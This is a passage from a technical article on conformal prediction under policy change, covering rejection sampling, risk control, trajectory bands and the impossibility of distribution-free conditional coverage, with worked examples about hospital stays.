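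Most of what statisticians have proved here concerns a simpler change, covariate shift, in which the mix of patients changes but the distribution of returns for a given record does not. In simulations with an 80 percent target, *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) found that weighting gives C heavier tails. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, works out how much wider the distribution becomes. For bounded weights and large n, C is roughly normal around 1−α with variance

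[α²K² + (1−2α) E(v·1{S > q})] / n.

Here v is the weight, K² is its mean square over the logged episodes, S is the score and q is the true cutoff. The expectation is over the new population and counts the weight only where the score exceeds q. The variance therefore depends on whether the heavily weighted patients are also the ones whose returns are hard to predict.

In Pournaderi's running example, a subgroup makes up 0.05 percent of the logged data and about 1 percent of the new population, and the target coverage is 95 percent. This shift raises the standard deviation of C by about a tenth if the subgroup's scores are like everyone else's, and more than doubles it if they are the largest of all. Choosing the single threshold another way can't entirely avoid the problem, because for every such rule Pournaderi constructs a score distribution on which coverage differs from the target by an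 amount of order √(K²α(1−α)/n).

*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) derives a large-sample distribution for all coverage levels at once and a matching bootstrap. Both can replace the Beta distribution when n is large, but neither is exact for any given n.

The one exception is when every weight is either 0 or the same constant B. The weighted cutoff is then an ordinary quantile of the episodes with weight B, and the Beta law holds exactly given the number of those episodes. An analyst can arrange this by discarding episodes at random instead of weighting them.

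### Discarding episodes to imitate the new policy

Wan, Li and Wu (2025), in *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits*, use this idea for episodes with a single decision. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". In this setting it means that, with probability at least 1−δ over the calibration data, the finished rule misses at most a share α of future episodes. The procedure has four steps:

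1. For each logged episode, divide the target policy's probability of the logged action by the behavior policy's. Let B be the largest value this ratio can take for any record and action.
2. Keep the episode with probability equal to its ratio divided by B, and discard it otherwise.
3. Split the retained episodes in two. Use one part to estimate a low and a high quantile of the return for each record, and the other part, M episodes, for calibration. The score is the distance by which a return lies outside the two quantiles, and it is negative for returns inside them.
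4. Find the largest number j for which a binomial variable with M trials and success probability α is at most j with probability no greater than δ. Take the (M−j)-th smallest score as the cutoff.

In the earlier example with drugs A and B, the ratios for a single decision are 0.625 and 2.5. Drug A accounts for 80 percent of the episodes in the log. The procedure keeps a quarter of these and all the episodes with drug B, so it retains 40 percent of the log, half with each drug. The matching scheme of Zhang and colleagues keeps 32 percent in the same case. Wan and colleagues prove that the retained episodes are independent draws from the distribution under the target policy. This requires no model of the returns, and the method also works when the action is a continuous dose.

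With 100 retained calibration episodes, a miss rate of 0.10 and a failure probability of 0.10, j is 5, because a binomial variable with 100 trials and success probability 0.10 is at most 5 with probability 5.8 percent and at most 6 with probability 11.7 percent. The cutoff is therefore the 95th smallest score, rather than the 91st used in the ordinary recipe. The 95th score is too low only if at most five of the 100 scores lie above the true 90th percentile, which happens in 5.8 percent of samples. The 91st score is too low in 45 percent of samples. Using the higher cutoff raises average coverage from 90 to 94 percent and makes the intervals wider.

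The binomial cutoff also needs fewer calibration episodes. With these settings, it gives a finite interval with 22 or more, whereas an older correction, which Wan and colleagues attribute to Vovk, would need at least 116.

Wan and colleagues tested the method in 1,000 simulated runs with a continuous action, 2,000 logged episodes per run and a coverage target of 80 percent. The weighted method of Taufiq and colleagues generally fell short of the target because Wan and colleagues fitted it with a single normal distribution, while the returns came from a mixture of two. Rejection sampling reached the target in most cases with both the ordinary and the binomial cutoff. But the ordinary cutoff doesn't control how often coverage falls short, which by the Beta law happens in nearly half of all samples. With the binomial cutoff, lowering δ from 0.5 to 0.01 made the intervals only moderately longer.

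If the analyst has to estimate the behavior policy, the guaranteed limit on the miss rate rises from α to α plus the average absolute error of the estimated ratios. Rejection sampling is random, so two analysts with the same log will obtain different intervals. It also wastes data, keeping on average one episode in B even if only a few patients have a ratio near B. Over ten decisions like the one above, B would be 2.5 to the tenth power, and rejection sampling would keep about one episode in 9,500. Wan and colleagues leave sequential decisions to future work.

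Wan and colleagues' guarantee holds the calibration data fixed but still averages over initial states. In the example of stable and unstable patients, an interval of constant width that covers 94 percent overall covers only about 71 percent of unstable patients. Wan and colleagues also prove that their interval approaches the ideal one for each record as data accumulate, but this result requires the estimated quantiles to converge to the true ones and does not depend on the binomial cutoff.

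### The same user, twenty times

Even when C is exactly 90 percent, a returning user's own miss rate may be very different from 10 percent. Suppose every user of a service has 20 episodes and the interval misses in 10 percent of all episodes, so users average two misses each. The table compares three ways those misses could be distributed among users. It assumes that each user's miss rate stays the same across episodes and that, given this rate, the episodes are independent.

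| How the misses fall | Users with at least one miss | Chance of a miss on a user's next visit after a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for every user | 88% | 10% |
| 43% for a fifth of users, 1.8% for the rest | 44% | 37% |
| Every time for a tenth of users, never for the rest | 10% | 100% |

With equal miss rates, about 88 percent of users have at least one miss in twenty episodes (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88), but only about 4 percent have five or more. If the misses are fully concentrated, nine users in ten never have one, and the tenth has twenty. Which pattern is worse depends on the harm. A patient may recover from one underestimated hospital stay, but a patient whose stay the model underestimates at every admission may never get the right care. Marginal coverage is identical in all three cases, but the last column differs, and anyone whose logs identify returning users can estimate it.

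Repeated visits also make the calibration less reliable. The Beta law requires independent episodes, and a thousand episodes from 50 users with 20 visits each are not independent. If each user's errors are nearly the same at every visit, those thousand episodes carry about as much information as 50 independent ones, and the standard deviation of C is around 4 percentage points instead of 1.

### Harm within an episode

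A return interval predicts a total, which doesn't show how the score varied during the episode. Suppose the hospital adds up a daily toxicity score over ten days. One patient scores 2 every day, and another scores 11 on one day and 1 on each of the other nine. Both totals are 20, so any given interval either contains both or misses both. If kidney damage starts at a daily score of 8, only the second patient is harmed.

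In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) define safety for robots and vehicles as staying in a safe state at every step, rather than keeping a summed cost low. Guaranteeing this requires a band around the predicted path that contains the entire true path, across all T steps, with probability 1−α.

The simplest construction, the union bound, builds a separate interval for each step with a miss rate of α/T, so the miss rates sum to at most α. For 20 steps and a 95 percent target, each interval needs 99.75 percent coverage, which takes at least 399 calibration episodes. The intervals are usually wider than necessary because a path that leaves its interval at one step tends to miss the next one too, and the union bound counts each miss separately.

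Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, give each episode a single score, the largest of its weighted errors:

R = max(a₁R₁, …, a_T R_T),

where R_t is the prediction error at step t. One ordinary conformal cutoff q̂ for R then gives a band of radius q̂/a_t at every step. Without the weights a_t, the large errors at late steps would make the band needlessly wide at the start. Cleaveland and colleagues choose the weights on separate calibration episodes to keep the scores exchangeable.

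A comparison of the union bound and the maximum score used a 95 percent target and 100 random splits of the data. For simulated pedestrians, predicted 20 steps ahead, the union bound covered 99.45 percent of whole paths and the maximum score covered 95.58 percent. For the altitude of a simulated F16 fighter jet over 25 steps, the union bound covered 99.3 percent and the maximum score 95.3 percent. Both met the target, but in the pedestrian data the union bound missed only about a ninth as many paths as the target allowed, and its bands were correspondingly larger.

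These experiments involved no change of policy. In *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, Kuipers, Tumu and colleagues (2024) predict the paths of several agents after one of them switches policy, again using a maximum score and a 95 percent target. Checking every possible path against its own weight is infeasible, so they search for the largest weight among the paths that belong in the region and use it for all of them. The search can miss the true maximum. In a simulation with three agents, coverage fell below 95 percent at the larger policy shifts, though by much less than it did without weights.

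In up to 6.6 percent of the test cases, the weights were so large that the region was unbounded. An unbounded region always contains the true path, so it counts as a success in the coverage figure even though it excludes no path. Kuipers and colleagues add that when the policies differ too much, the ratio can become so large that only such trivial guarantees remain.

Bands for whole trajectories show when harm could occur, but their probability is still an average over initial states. Ma and colleagues combine maximum-score bands with a computation of all the states a system could reach, and they add a separate probability bound because the initial state is random. That bound also applies to initial states drawn at random, not to any particular one.

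### How far outside a miss lies

Coverage counts a stay one day above the interval the same as a stay 80 days above it. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) introduced a method that limits the average of a loss instead of the frequency of misses. The loss L(θ) has to lie between 0 and a maximum B, and it must never rise as the setting θ becomes more cautious. For the hospital, θ could be the half-width of the interval and L the number of days by which a stay falls outside it, capped at B. To keep the expected loss at or below a limit r, the method takes the smallest θ for which

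(L₁(θ) + … + L_n(θ) + B) / (n+1) ≤ r.

The added B is the largest loss the new episode could have. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives a short proof. It considers a hypothetical rule that also uses the new episode's loss and picks the smallest θ at which the average loss over all n+1 episodes is at most r. This choice doesn't depend on the order of the episodes, so by exchangeability the new episode's expected loss is at most r. The real rule counts the new episode's loss as B, so it never picks a smaller θ, and since a larger θ cannot raise the loss, the same bound holds. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction.

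With the 19 errors from the earlier example, a cap of 10 days and a limit of 1 day, the losses can total at most 10 days, since (10 + 10)/20 = 1. The half-width is then about 3.1 days, less than the 5.2 days that 90 percent coverage requires, and five of the 19 calibration stays fall outside the interval. If the worst error had been 90 days instead of 9.0, the half-width would have risen to 5.2 days, while the ordinary cutoff would not have changed. An error of 900 days would have had no further effect, because of the cap. A higher cap takes more of the tail into account but needs more data. With a cap of 30 days and a limit of half a day, the rule requires at least 59 calibration episodes.

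The loss can also be the largest excess at any moment of the episode, which captures harm that does not show in a total. Angelopoulos notes that the guarantee can fail arbitrarily badly when more caution does not always mean less harm. For example, if θ controls how far doctors reduce a dose, a larger θ lowers toxicity but may let the infection return. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes one repair, which replaces the loss at each θ with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but can force a very cautious choice. Angelopoulos instead accepts a looser limit, which depends on how much the chosen θ changes when one episode is removed from the data.

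Risk control also averages over patients. If the expected excess is limited to 1 day, the unstable fifth of patients can still exceed their intervals by 5 days on average, as long as the others never exceed theirs.

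## Why no method can promise 90 percent in every initial state

One interval width for all patients left the unstable fifth with 57 percent coverage, and giving that group its own width would fix the problem in this example. But splitting the groups further, or letting the width depend on the whole record, cannot give a useful guarantee of 90 percent coverage for every patient. A theorem from 2012 shows that if a method guarantees 90 percent coverage in every initial state, whatever the distribution of the data, its intervals must be too wide to be useful.

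Detailed records don't repeat. If x holds a patient's age, weight, blood pressure and twenty laboratory values, the logs contain no earlier patient with exactly that x. Coverage at x depends on how long patients with that record stay, so the hospital has no direct evidence about it. The hospital can use evidence from similar patients only if it assumes that they have similar stays, and a distribution-free guarantee doesn't make that assumption.

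### The theorem

An atom is a single initial state with positive probability, so it appears repeatedly in a large enough log. A continuous measurement such as body weight has no atoms if the scale is fine enough.

Let C(x) be the set of returns that a method predicts for initial state x after seeing n logged episodes. The method can be conformal or not, use any model, and even toss coins. Suppose that for every distribution of episodes, and for all x except perhaps a collection with total probability zero,

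P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α.

Then, for every distribution whose initial states have no atoms,

P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α for every initial state x and every return y.

In the last line, x and y are fixed, and the probability is taken over the logs the hospital might have collected. The number y need not be a plausible return for x. With α = 0.10, the interval for a healthy 25-year-old with a mild infection must contain a stay of 400 days for at least nine in ten of those logs, and the same is true of a stay of 4,000 days.

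Lei and Wasserman proved the original lemma in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012). Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) gave a version that also covers predictions of categories. The theorem also rules out a method that gives narrow intervals when the data are well behaved and wide ones only when they are not, because its conclusion holds for every distribution without atoms, including the smoothest.

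### The proof

Take α = 0.10, a log of 1,000 episodes, and a stay of 400 days as the return y.

1. Draw a region around x so small that only one patient in 100,000 falls into it. This is possible because no single record has a probability of its own.
2. Imagine a second hospital. The same kinds of patients arrive there, and outside the region their stays follow the same distribution as before. Inside the region, every patient stays exactly 400 days.
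3. The method promises 90 percent coverage for every distribution, so the promise holds at the second hospital as well. A patient in the region stays 400 days for certain, so an interval that contains the return contains 400. Logs from the second hospital must therefore produce an interval with 400 in it at least 90 percent of the time.
4. The two hospitals differ only in the region. The probability that none of the 1,000 logged patients falls into it is 0.99999 to the power of 1,000, or 99 percent. In that case nothing in the log shows which hospital it came from.
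5. The method has only the log to go on. At the first hospital, then, its interval must contain 400 at least 90 − 1 = 89 percent of the time.
6. With a region of one patient in ten million, the same steps give 89.99 percent. Regions can be as small as one likes, so the bound is 90 percent.

Strictly, this argument allows exceptions with total probability zero. We can remove them by giving the second hospital a few extra patients with exactly the record x, all of whom stay 400 days. That record then has positive probability, so the promise must hold for it.

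The steps do not depend on the number 400 or the size of the log. With a million episodes, a region containing one patient in 100 million again has a 99 percent chance of not appearing in the log.

The argument also works in reverse. Suppose the hospital's method is sensible and its interval near x contains 400 days for only one log in a hundred. Then its coverage in that region at the second hospital is at most about 2 percent, and the problem would be undetectable in 99 logs out of 100.

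Switching to a new policy does not remove this limit, even if the hospital knows the action probabilities of both policies exactly. In the second hospital, patients in the region stay 400 days under both the doctors and the new rule, because the dose does not affect how long they stay.

### The price in interval length

The expected length of C(x) is the probability that C(x) contains y, summed over all possible returns y (or integrated, if returns are continuous). If each of these probabilities is at least 0.9 and returns lie between 0 and 100, the expected length is at least 90. This bound applies to a hospital that discharges everyone by day 100. It also applies to a process that runs forever with rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, because its return can lie anywhere from 0 to 100.

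If returns have no upper limit, the expected length is infinite, and Vovk proves that the length itself is infinite with probability at least 1 − α. His proof also changes the returns in a small region, but in a different way. Suppose the method gave sets of 30 days or less more often than this result allows, and the returns in the region were then spread evenly over 3,000 days. A 30-day set would contain at most 1 percent of them, so the method would fail to provide the promised 90 percent coverage there. Again, the change could almost never be detected from the log.

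A method that ignores the data achieves the same length. It outputs the full range of possible values with probability 0.9 and the empty set otherwise. Its coverage is exactly 90 percent for every patient, and its expected length is 90 when returns lie between 0 and 100. Vovk points out that this method is also why no larger number can replace 1 − α in the theorem.

### The same limit in the language of tests

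*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) derives the result from known results about hypothesis tests. Every prediction set corresponds to a test applied to each candidate return, and the set contains the candidates that the test accepts. Coverage of 90 percent means that the test rejects the true return at most 10 percent of the time.

The length of the set depends on the opposite error, accepting a return that the test should reject. The expected length is 100 times the probability that the test accepts a return drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 100. Short intervals therefore need a test with high power, meaning one that usually rejects such a return.

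But a method with conditional coverage must also work if the true returns at x are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Since x has probability zero, this doesn't change the distribution of the logs. The random return that the test ought to reject is then indistinguishable from a true return, which the test may reject at most 10 percent of the time. The test's power is therefore at most 10 percent, and the interval's expected length is at least 90. The general inequality used here appears in a 1955 paper by Charles Kraft, who credited it to Lucien Le Cam. Under this inequality, the power of a test can exceed α by at most the distance between the two sets of distributions it has to tell apart, which is zero in this case.

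This derivation is shorter than the one with two hospitals because Tibshirani and colleagues require coverage at every x where data can occur, without allowing exceptions of probability zero. They can therefore change the returns at x alone. They also rederive an older result, that any method with marginal coverage for all exchangeable data is a form of conformal prediction. Switching to another distribution-free method therefore does not avoid the limit.

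### Records that could repeat but rarely do

A practical person may object that the theorem, read literally, does not apply to hospital records because they are not continuous. Computers store weights to one decimal place, so the number of possible records is finite and each has some positive probability.

Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, close this gap. They call a distribution (ε, δ)-indiscrete if every set of states with probability at least δ contains a smaller set whose probability is positive but at most ε. Suppose a distribution meets this condition with ε/n in place of ε, where n is the number of logged episodes. A method with distribution-free conditional coverage then returns an infinitely long interval with probability at least

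1 − α − 2√ε,

except perhaps at states with a total probability below δ.

Suppose there are ten million equally likely records and 1,000 logged episodes. Then ε is 0.0001, and the interval is infinite with probability at least 88 percent at every record. The steps of the proof above give a higher figure here. A particular record has at most one chance in 10,000 of being in the log, so each return is in the interval with probability at least 89.99 percent. With 100 equally likely records, ε would be 10 and the bound would rule nothing out. The result depends on whether the log is likely to contain the state, and rounding the measurements to one decimal place hardly changes that.

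Duchi and colleagues prove the same result for whole environments. A company with logs from m hospitals might want to promise each new hospital that, with high probability, the intervals will contain the returns of 90 percent of its patients. If a new hospital is unlikely to match an earlier one exactly, and the interval has the same width for all patients within a hospital, that width must again be infinite most of the time. Here m takes the place of n in the condition, so forty hospitals count as forty observations, however many patients each has treated.

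### Promising 90 percent to every large group

Guaranteeing coverage for every single patient may be too much to ask. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) considers a weaker requirement, coverage of 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. Any set of initial states that large counts as a group, whether or not it has a name.

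An easy way to meet this demand is to run an ordinary conformal method with marginal coverage 1 − αδ, which is 99.5 percent when α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05. The earlier bound on a group's miss rate, α/p, then becomes αδ/p, which is at most α for every group of share p ≥ δ. For a group with 5 percent of the patients, the bound is 0.5/5, or 10 percent.

This takes at least 199 calibration episodes instead of nine. If errors follow one normal distribution for all patients, the half-width grows from 1.64 to 2.81 standard deviations, or by 71 percent. For the stable and unstable patients of the earlier example, a common half-width would have to rise from 2.37 to 6.72 days. Stable patients need a half-width of only 1.64 days for 90 percent coverage, so their intervals would be four times as wide as necessary. The method is crude because it widens the interval for everybody without identifying which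 patients are hard to predict.

Barber and colleagues prove that nothing essentially better exists. Let L(1−t) be the shortest average length that intervals with marginal coverage 1−t can have when their designer knows the distribution exactly. Any method that covers every group of share δ, for every distribution, has an expected length of at least

inf over c in [0, 1] of (1−α)/(1−cα) × L(1−cαδ)

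whenever initial states have no atoms. The number c allows for a trick with randomness. A method can build intervals with the even higher coverage 1 − cαδ, return them with probability (1−α)/(1−cα), and return the empty set otherwise. Within any group of share δ, the intervals miss at most a fraction cα, so coverage is at least (1−α)/(1−cα) × (1−cα) = 1−α. The table shows what this does for normal errors with a standard deviation of 1 day, again with α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05.

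| c | Coverage of the intervals | How often the method returns one | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | always | 5.61 days |
| 0.5 | 99.75% | 94.7% | 5.73 days |
| 0.1 | 99.95% | 90.9% | 6.33 days |
| 0 | 100% (all values) | 90% | infinite |

The trick doesn't help here, and the shortest possible interval is the plain 99.5 percent interval. An ordinary 90 percent interval would be 3.29 days long. For the stable and unstable patients, a designer who knows everything can reach 90 percent in both groups with an average half-width of 2.30 days. A method that guarantees 90 percent in every group of 5 percent of patients needs an average half-width of at least 3.86 days, however well it adapts to the patient.

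Covering arbitrary groups requires very wide intervals because some groups can be identified only in hindsight, even though the hospital could describe them by their records at admission. Suppose the whole population is a list of 100 million patients drawn from the distribution. All their records differ, because no single record has positive probability. The patients with the most extreme returns, say 5 percent of the list, then have records that form a set of initial states with a 5 percent share. The promise covers these patients as a group, so their intervals must contain their extreme returns 90 percent of the time.

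When a log of 1,000 episodes and one new patient are drawn from the list, the chance that the same person appears twice is only about 0.5 percent. Without a repeat, the draw looks just like one from the real distribution, so the conclusion carries over to the real hospital, with an error that can be made arbitrarily small by using a longer list. Barber and colleagues thereby show that coverage for every group of patients implies coverage for every set of pairs (x, y) with the same share. An interval that must usually contain even the 5 percent of returns it is most likely to miss has to be nearly as wide as a 99.5 percent interval.

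Allowing exceptions doesn't help much either. Suppose a method guarantees 90 percent coverage at all initial states except a set with a total probability of 0.5 percent. In a group with 5 percent of the patients, the exceptions make up at most a tenth, so even if every exception is a miss, the group's miss rate is at most 10 + 10 = 20 percent. The method therefore guarantees 80 percent coverage for every group of that size, and the lower bound applies with α = 0.20. *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (Vovk, 2024) describes coverage for all large groups as a trivial corollary of unconditional prediction.

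### How many groups are too many

The long-list argument works only if some group contains exactly the marked patients. If the hospital restricts its promise to a collection of groups fixed in advance, the collection may not include such a group. How much this restriction helps depends on the collection's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a standard measure of its complexity.

A collection of groups shatters a set of patients if, for every possible selection from the set, some group contains the selected patients and none of the others. The collection's VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, the collection of all groups of the form "aged between a and b" has a VC dimension of 2. These groups can pick out neither, either one, or both of two patients aged 30 and 60, but with three patients, no age range contains the youngest and the oldest without the one between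 them. A list of 1,000 named groups has a VC dimension of at most 9, since shattering ten patients would take 1,024 groups.

Barber and colleagues prove one result for very rich collections and one for simple ones. If the collection shatters almost every set of 2n + 2 patients, where n is the number of logged episodes, the lower bound for arbitrary groups applies unchanged. The number comes from the proof, which draws n + 1 patients with marked returns and n + 1 without, and needs a group that separates them. (This version assumes a promise for all exchangeable data. For independent episodes alone, they can prove it only when the dimension is far above n².)

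If the VC dimension is well below δn/log²n, where n is now the number of calibration episodes, a modified conformal method can keep the promise with intervals of reasonable length. It computes a cutoff for every sufficiently large group the patient belongs to and uses the largest cutoff. With δ = 0.05, δn/log²n is about 6 for 10,000 calibration episodes and about 260 for a million. The theorem also contains a constant whose value the paper doesn't give, so these figures are only orders of magnitude. For a hospital with 10,000 episodes, neither result covers VC dimensions between about 6 and 20,002.

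"Reasonable" is also relative to the best interval that is symmetric around the same fitted model and takes its cutoff from the same groups. Barber and colleagues show that the method approaches the shortest possible interval when the model converges to the true mean and the errors have the same distribution at every x. In that case an ordinary conformal interval would also end up with the same coverage at every x, so the extra guarantee adds little length where it is least needed.

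For a patient, the most natural groups probably consist of people with similar records. If a record consists of d numbers, one can define each group as a ball, meaning all records within some distance of a center. The VC dimension of these balls is d + 1, which is small enough to cause no problem for five laboratory values. For a robot whose initial state is a camera image of 100 by 100 pixels, d is 10,000, and with fewer than 5,000 logged episodes, a guarantee for all large balls requires intervals as wide as a guarantee for all large groups does.

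### What the theorem leaves possible

The theorem limits what a method can guarantee for all distributions. With a good model and a well-chosen score, coverage in a particular hospital may still be close to 90 percent for every patient, but nobody can guarantee this from the logs alone.

This limit does not apply when there are only a few initial states and each occurs often. Vovk notes that a method can then calibrate for each state using only the episodes that started there. A finite 90 percent interval requires at least nine visits to the state. For a state with a probability of 1 percent and a log of 1,000 episodes, the expected number of visits is ten, but about a third of such logs contain fewer than nine. A hospital can also reduce the number of states by recording less, for instance only the age bracket and the ward. Each combination then gets 90 percent coverage, but only on average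 over patients who may differ a great deal. This is equivalent to calibrating separately for a short list of named groups, which the theorem also permits.

The other way to guarantee 90 percent in every initial state is to make assumptions about the distribution. The review *Conformal Prediction* (2020) mentions the extreme case in which the analyst knows the distribution or is willing to postulate one, as in Bayesian statistics. Ordinary linear regression assumes less, namely that the return is a linear function of the record plus normal noise with the same variance for everyone. Under these assumptions, as Tibshirani and colleagues recall, the textbook prediction interval contains the return with probability exactly 1 − α at every x, for any sample larger than the number of coefficients. But this guarantee depends on equal variance, and the variance differs between the stable and unstable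 patients.

A weaker assumption is smoothness, which means that stays change only gradually with the record. This rules out the second hospital in the proof, where patients in one tiny region stay 400 days. Methods that give more weight to similar patients can then bring coverage close to 90 percent at nearly every x as the log grows. Lei and Wasserman constructed such a method in the same paper as their negative result.

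The logs can't confirm the smoothness assumption, however. If a log has a 99 percent chance of missing a region where everyone stays 400 days, finding no such stays in it doesn't rule that region out. Support for the assumption has to come from elsewhere, such as what doctors know about the disease or engineers know about the robot. Barber and colleagues leave open whether a method could adapt its guarantee to the data, covering small groups when the distribution is well behaved and giving only the marginal guarantee when it isn't.

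## Calibrating separately for named groups

Without assuming anything about how stays depend on the record, a hospital can still promise 90 percent coverage to each group on a short list. The list might consist of stable and unstable patients, or of a few age brackets. If every patient belongs to exactly one group, the hospital applies the standard recipe once per group:

1. Fix the model and the groups before looking at the calibration episodes. Membership must depend only on the initial state x.
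2. Divide the calibration episodes by group, and let n_g be the number in group g.
3. In each group, take the ⌈(n_g+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score as the cutoff q̂_g.
4. For a new patient, find the group and return every y whose score is at most that group's cutoff.

Statisticians call this Mondrian conformal prediction, because the partition resembles the rectangles in a Mondrian painting. The ranking argument applies within each group, so each group's coverage is at least 1−α and, if no scores tie, at most 1−α + 1/(n_g+1).

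Calibrating separately gives each group the half-width it needs for 90 percent coverage, which is 1.645 days for stable patients and 4.93 days for unstable patients. The average interval is 4.61 days long, compared with 4.74 days for the pooled interval. Overall coverage stays at 90 percent whatever the mix of patients.

Separate calibration, however, gives longer intervals on average than 90 percent overall coverage requires. The shortest average length at that coverage is 4.36 days, with half-widths of about 1.87 days for stable patients and 3.42 days for unstable ones, but coverage among unstable patients is then only 75 percent. Stable patients can be covered with shorter intervals, so ranking methods by average length at a fixed overall coverage favors those that cover unstable patients less often.

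Each group now needs at least nine calibration episodes for a finite 90 percent interval. For a group with 1 percent of all patients, the hospital needs about 1,440 calibration episodes to have a 95 percent chance of getting at least nine from that group. A cutoff based on only nine episodes is also unreliable. With the calibration data fixed, the group's coverage follows a Beta(9, 1) distribution, so it is below 80 percent for 13 percent of calibration samples. When there are many groups, some are nearly certain to have low coverage by chance. With 50 groups and 99 calibration episodes in each, the hospital should expect about three groups to have coverage below 85 percent.

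### Groups under a new policy

Suppose the hospital adopts the new dosing rule and wants 90 percent coverage in each group under that rule. Taufiq and colleagues give a procedure in an appendix. It runs their weighted method separately in each group, so a calibration episode from group g gets the share

p_i = w(x_i,y_i) / (Σ_{j in g} w(x_j,y_j) + w(x,y)),

where the sum includes only episodes from g. The remaining share goes to an imaginary score of infinity, as before.

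The weights w compare the two policies across all patients, whereas the guarantee now concerns only group g. The proof needs the ratio between two distributions that are both restricted to g. Restricting a distribution to a group divides its probabilities by the total probability of the group, so the correct ratio is

w(x,y) × P_behavior(g) / P_target(g).

The second factor is the same for every episode in the group. It multiplies the numerator of p_i and every term of the denominator, so it cancels, and the original theorem applies within the group. If the groups depend only on the record, the factor equals 1 because the same patients arrive under both policies.

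The cancellation also removes some estimation errors. If the hospital overestimates the weights by 30 percent for all unstable patients, the shares within that group don't change, whereas pooled calibration would count those patients' errors too heavily. Estimation errors that vary within the group remain. In the earlier example, where the weights were wrong by 0.4 on average for the unstable fifth, pooled calibration guaranteed those patients only 30 percent coverage. Separate calibration guarantees them 1 − 0.1 − ½ × 0.4, or 70 percent, provided the estimated weights have the right average in the group.

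With weighted episodes, the cutoff for a candidate return is finite only if the weights of the group's calibration episodes add up to at least nine times the candidate's own weight. When all weights are 1, this is the minimum of nine episodes. For a candidate with weight 2.5, the group's weights must add up to 22.5. Long episodes make the condition much harder to meet. In the earlier example with ten decisions, 1,000 logged unstable patients carried about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones, so this group may well get infinite intervals. Pooled calibration would give them a finite interval, but only by relying on the errors of stable patients.

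### Groups defined by the outcome

The proof by Taufiq and colleagues allows a group to be any set of pairs (x,y), so a group can depend on the outcome as well as the record. In their experiment with website recommendations, they made each level of relevance a group. Nobody knows the outcome of a new episode in advance, so the method tests every candidate outcome. To decide whether relevance 2 belongs in the set, it compares that candidate's score only with the scores of calibration episodes in which the relevance was 2. The new policy changes how often each level of relevance occurs, so the factor P_behavior(g)/P_target(g) is not 1, but it still cancels.

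Coverage rose to 100 percent for relevance 0 and 1, where it had been lowest. It was 99.0 percent for relevance 2, 96.4 percent for relevance 3 and 92.8 percent for relevance 4. Overall coverage rose from 89.6 to 94.1 percent. Taufiq and colleagues attribute the excess coverage to the small number of episodes with low relevance, and they prefer it to too little coverage where safety matters. However, a set that includes relevance 0 whenever it is the true value may also include it for many good recommendations, which makes the set less informative.

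A doctor at admission knows x and wants coverage given x, which coverage given the outcome does not provide. Suppose that of 1,000 patients, 100 have a long stay and 900 a short one. 100 of the 1,000 are frail, and of these, 10 have a long stay and 90 a short one. If the prediction set contains only the wrong outcome for every frail patient and includes the right one for everybody else, it covers 90 percent of the long stays and 90 percent of the short stays, but none of the frail patients.

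The opposite failure can also occur. If every patient has a 5 percent chance of a complication that leads to a stay of 32 days, an interval that always leaves out 32 days can have 95 percent coverage at every initial state but zero coverage among patients with the complication. Someone worried about long stays might therefore calibrate by outcome as well, for instance with one group for stays up to 30 days and another for longer ones.

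### Taking the widest interval

A patient can be over 80, diabetic and unstable at the same time. The largest-cutoff rule of Barber and colleagues can handle such overlaps. A patient in group G never gets a smaller cutoff than the one calibrated on G, so coverage in G is at least as high as G's own cutoff would provide.

Their rule ignores groups with too few calibration episodes. If the guarantee covers groups with at least 5 percent of patients and there are 10,000 calibration episodes, the rule includes only groups with at least 405 of them. The threshold is below 500 because a group with a true share of 5 percent can easily be underrepresented by chance. The rule also raises each group's quantile level by 1/n, where n is the total number of calibration episodes, to make up for the small chance that a group covered by the guarantee still falls below the threshold.

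Barber and colleagues include the whole population among the groups, so no patient's cutoff can be smaller than the pooled one. The Alzheimer's repair by Zhong and colleagues relied on the same minimum. In the running example, stable patients would keep the pooled half-width of 2.37 days and unstable patients would get 4.93. The average interval length would be 5.76 days, a quarter more than with two separate cutoffs, and overall coverage would be 96.6 percent. The excess grows with the number of overlapping groups, because a patient in ten groups gets the largest of the ten cutoffs. The largest cutoff is easy to find for a short list of groups, but a collection such as all balls around all possible records is infinite, and Barber and colleagues leave open how to compute it efficiently in that case.

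### Fitting the cutoff by quantile regression

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, avoid most of this excess by fitting one cutoff function for all the groups together. They start from another way of writing conditional coverage. An interval has coverage of exactly 1−α at every initial state (apart from exceptions with total probability zero) if and only if

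E[ f(X) × (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1−α)) ] = 0

for every function f of the initial state. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the interval contains the return and 0 if it misses. Distribution-free methods can't achieve this for every f, so Gibbs and colleagues require it only for a chosen class of functions. If the class contains only constants, the condition is marginal coverage. If it contains the function that is 1 for patients over 80 and 0 for everyone else, the condition includes 90 percent coverage for patients over 80.

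A nonnegative f can also describe a change in the mix of patients. If the class contains f(x) = age, the hospital gets 90 percent coverage for a population in which the share of patients at each age is scaled in proportion to that age.

The method depends on a property of the pinball loss, which statisticians use to estimate quantiles. For a cutoff θ and a score s, the loss is

(1−α)(s − θ) if s ≥ θ, and α(θ − s) if s < θ.

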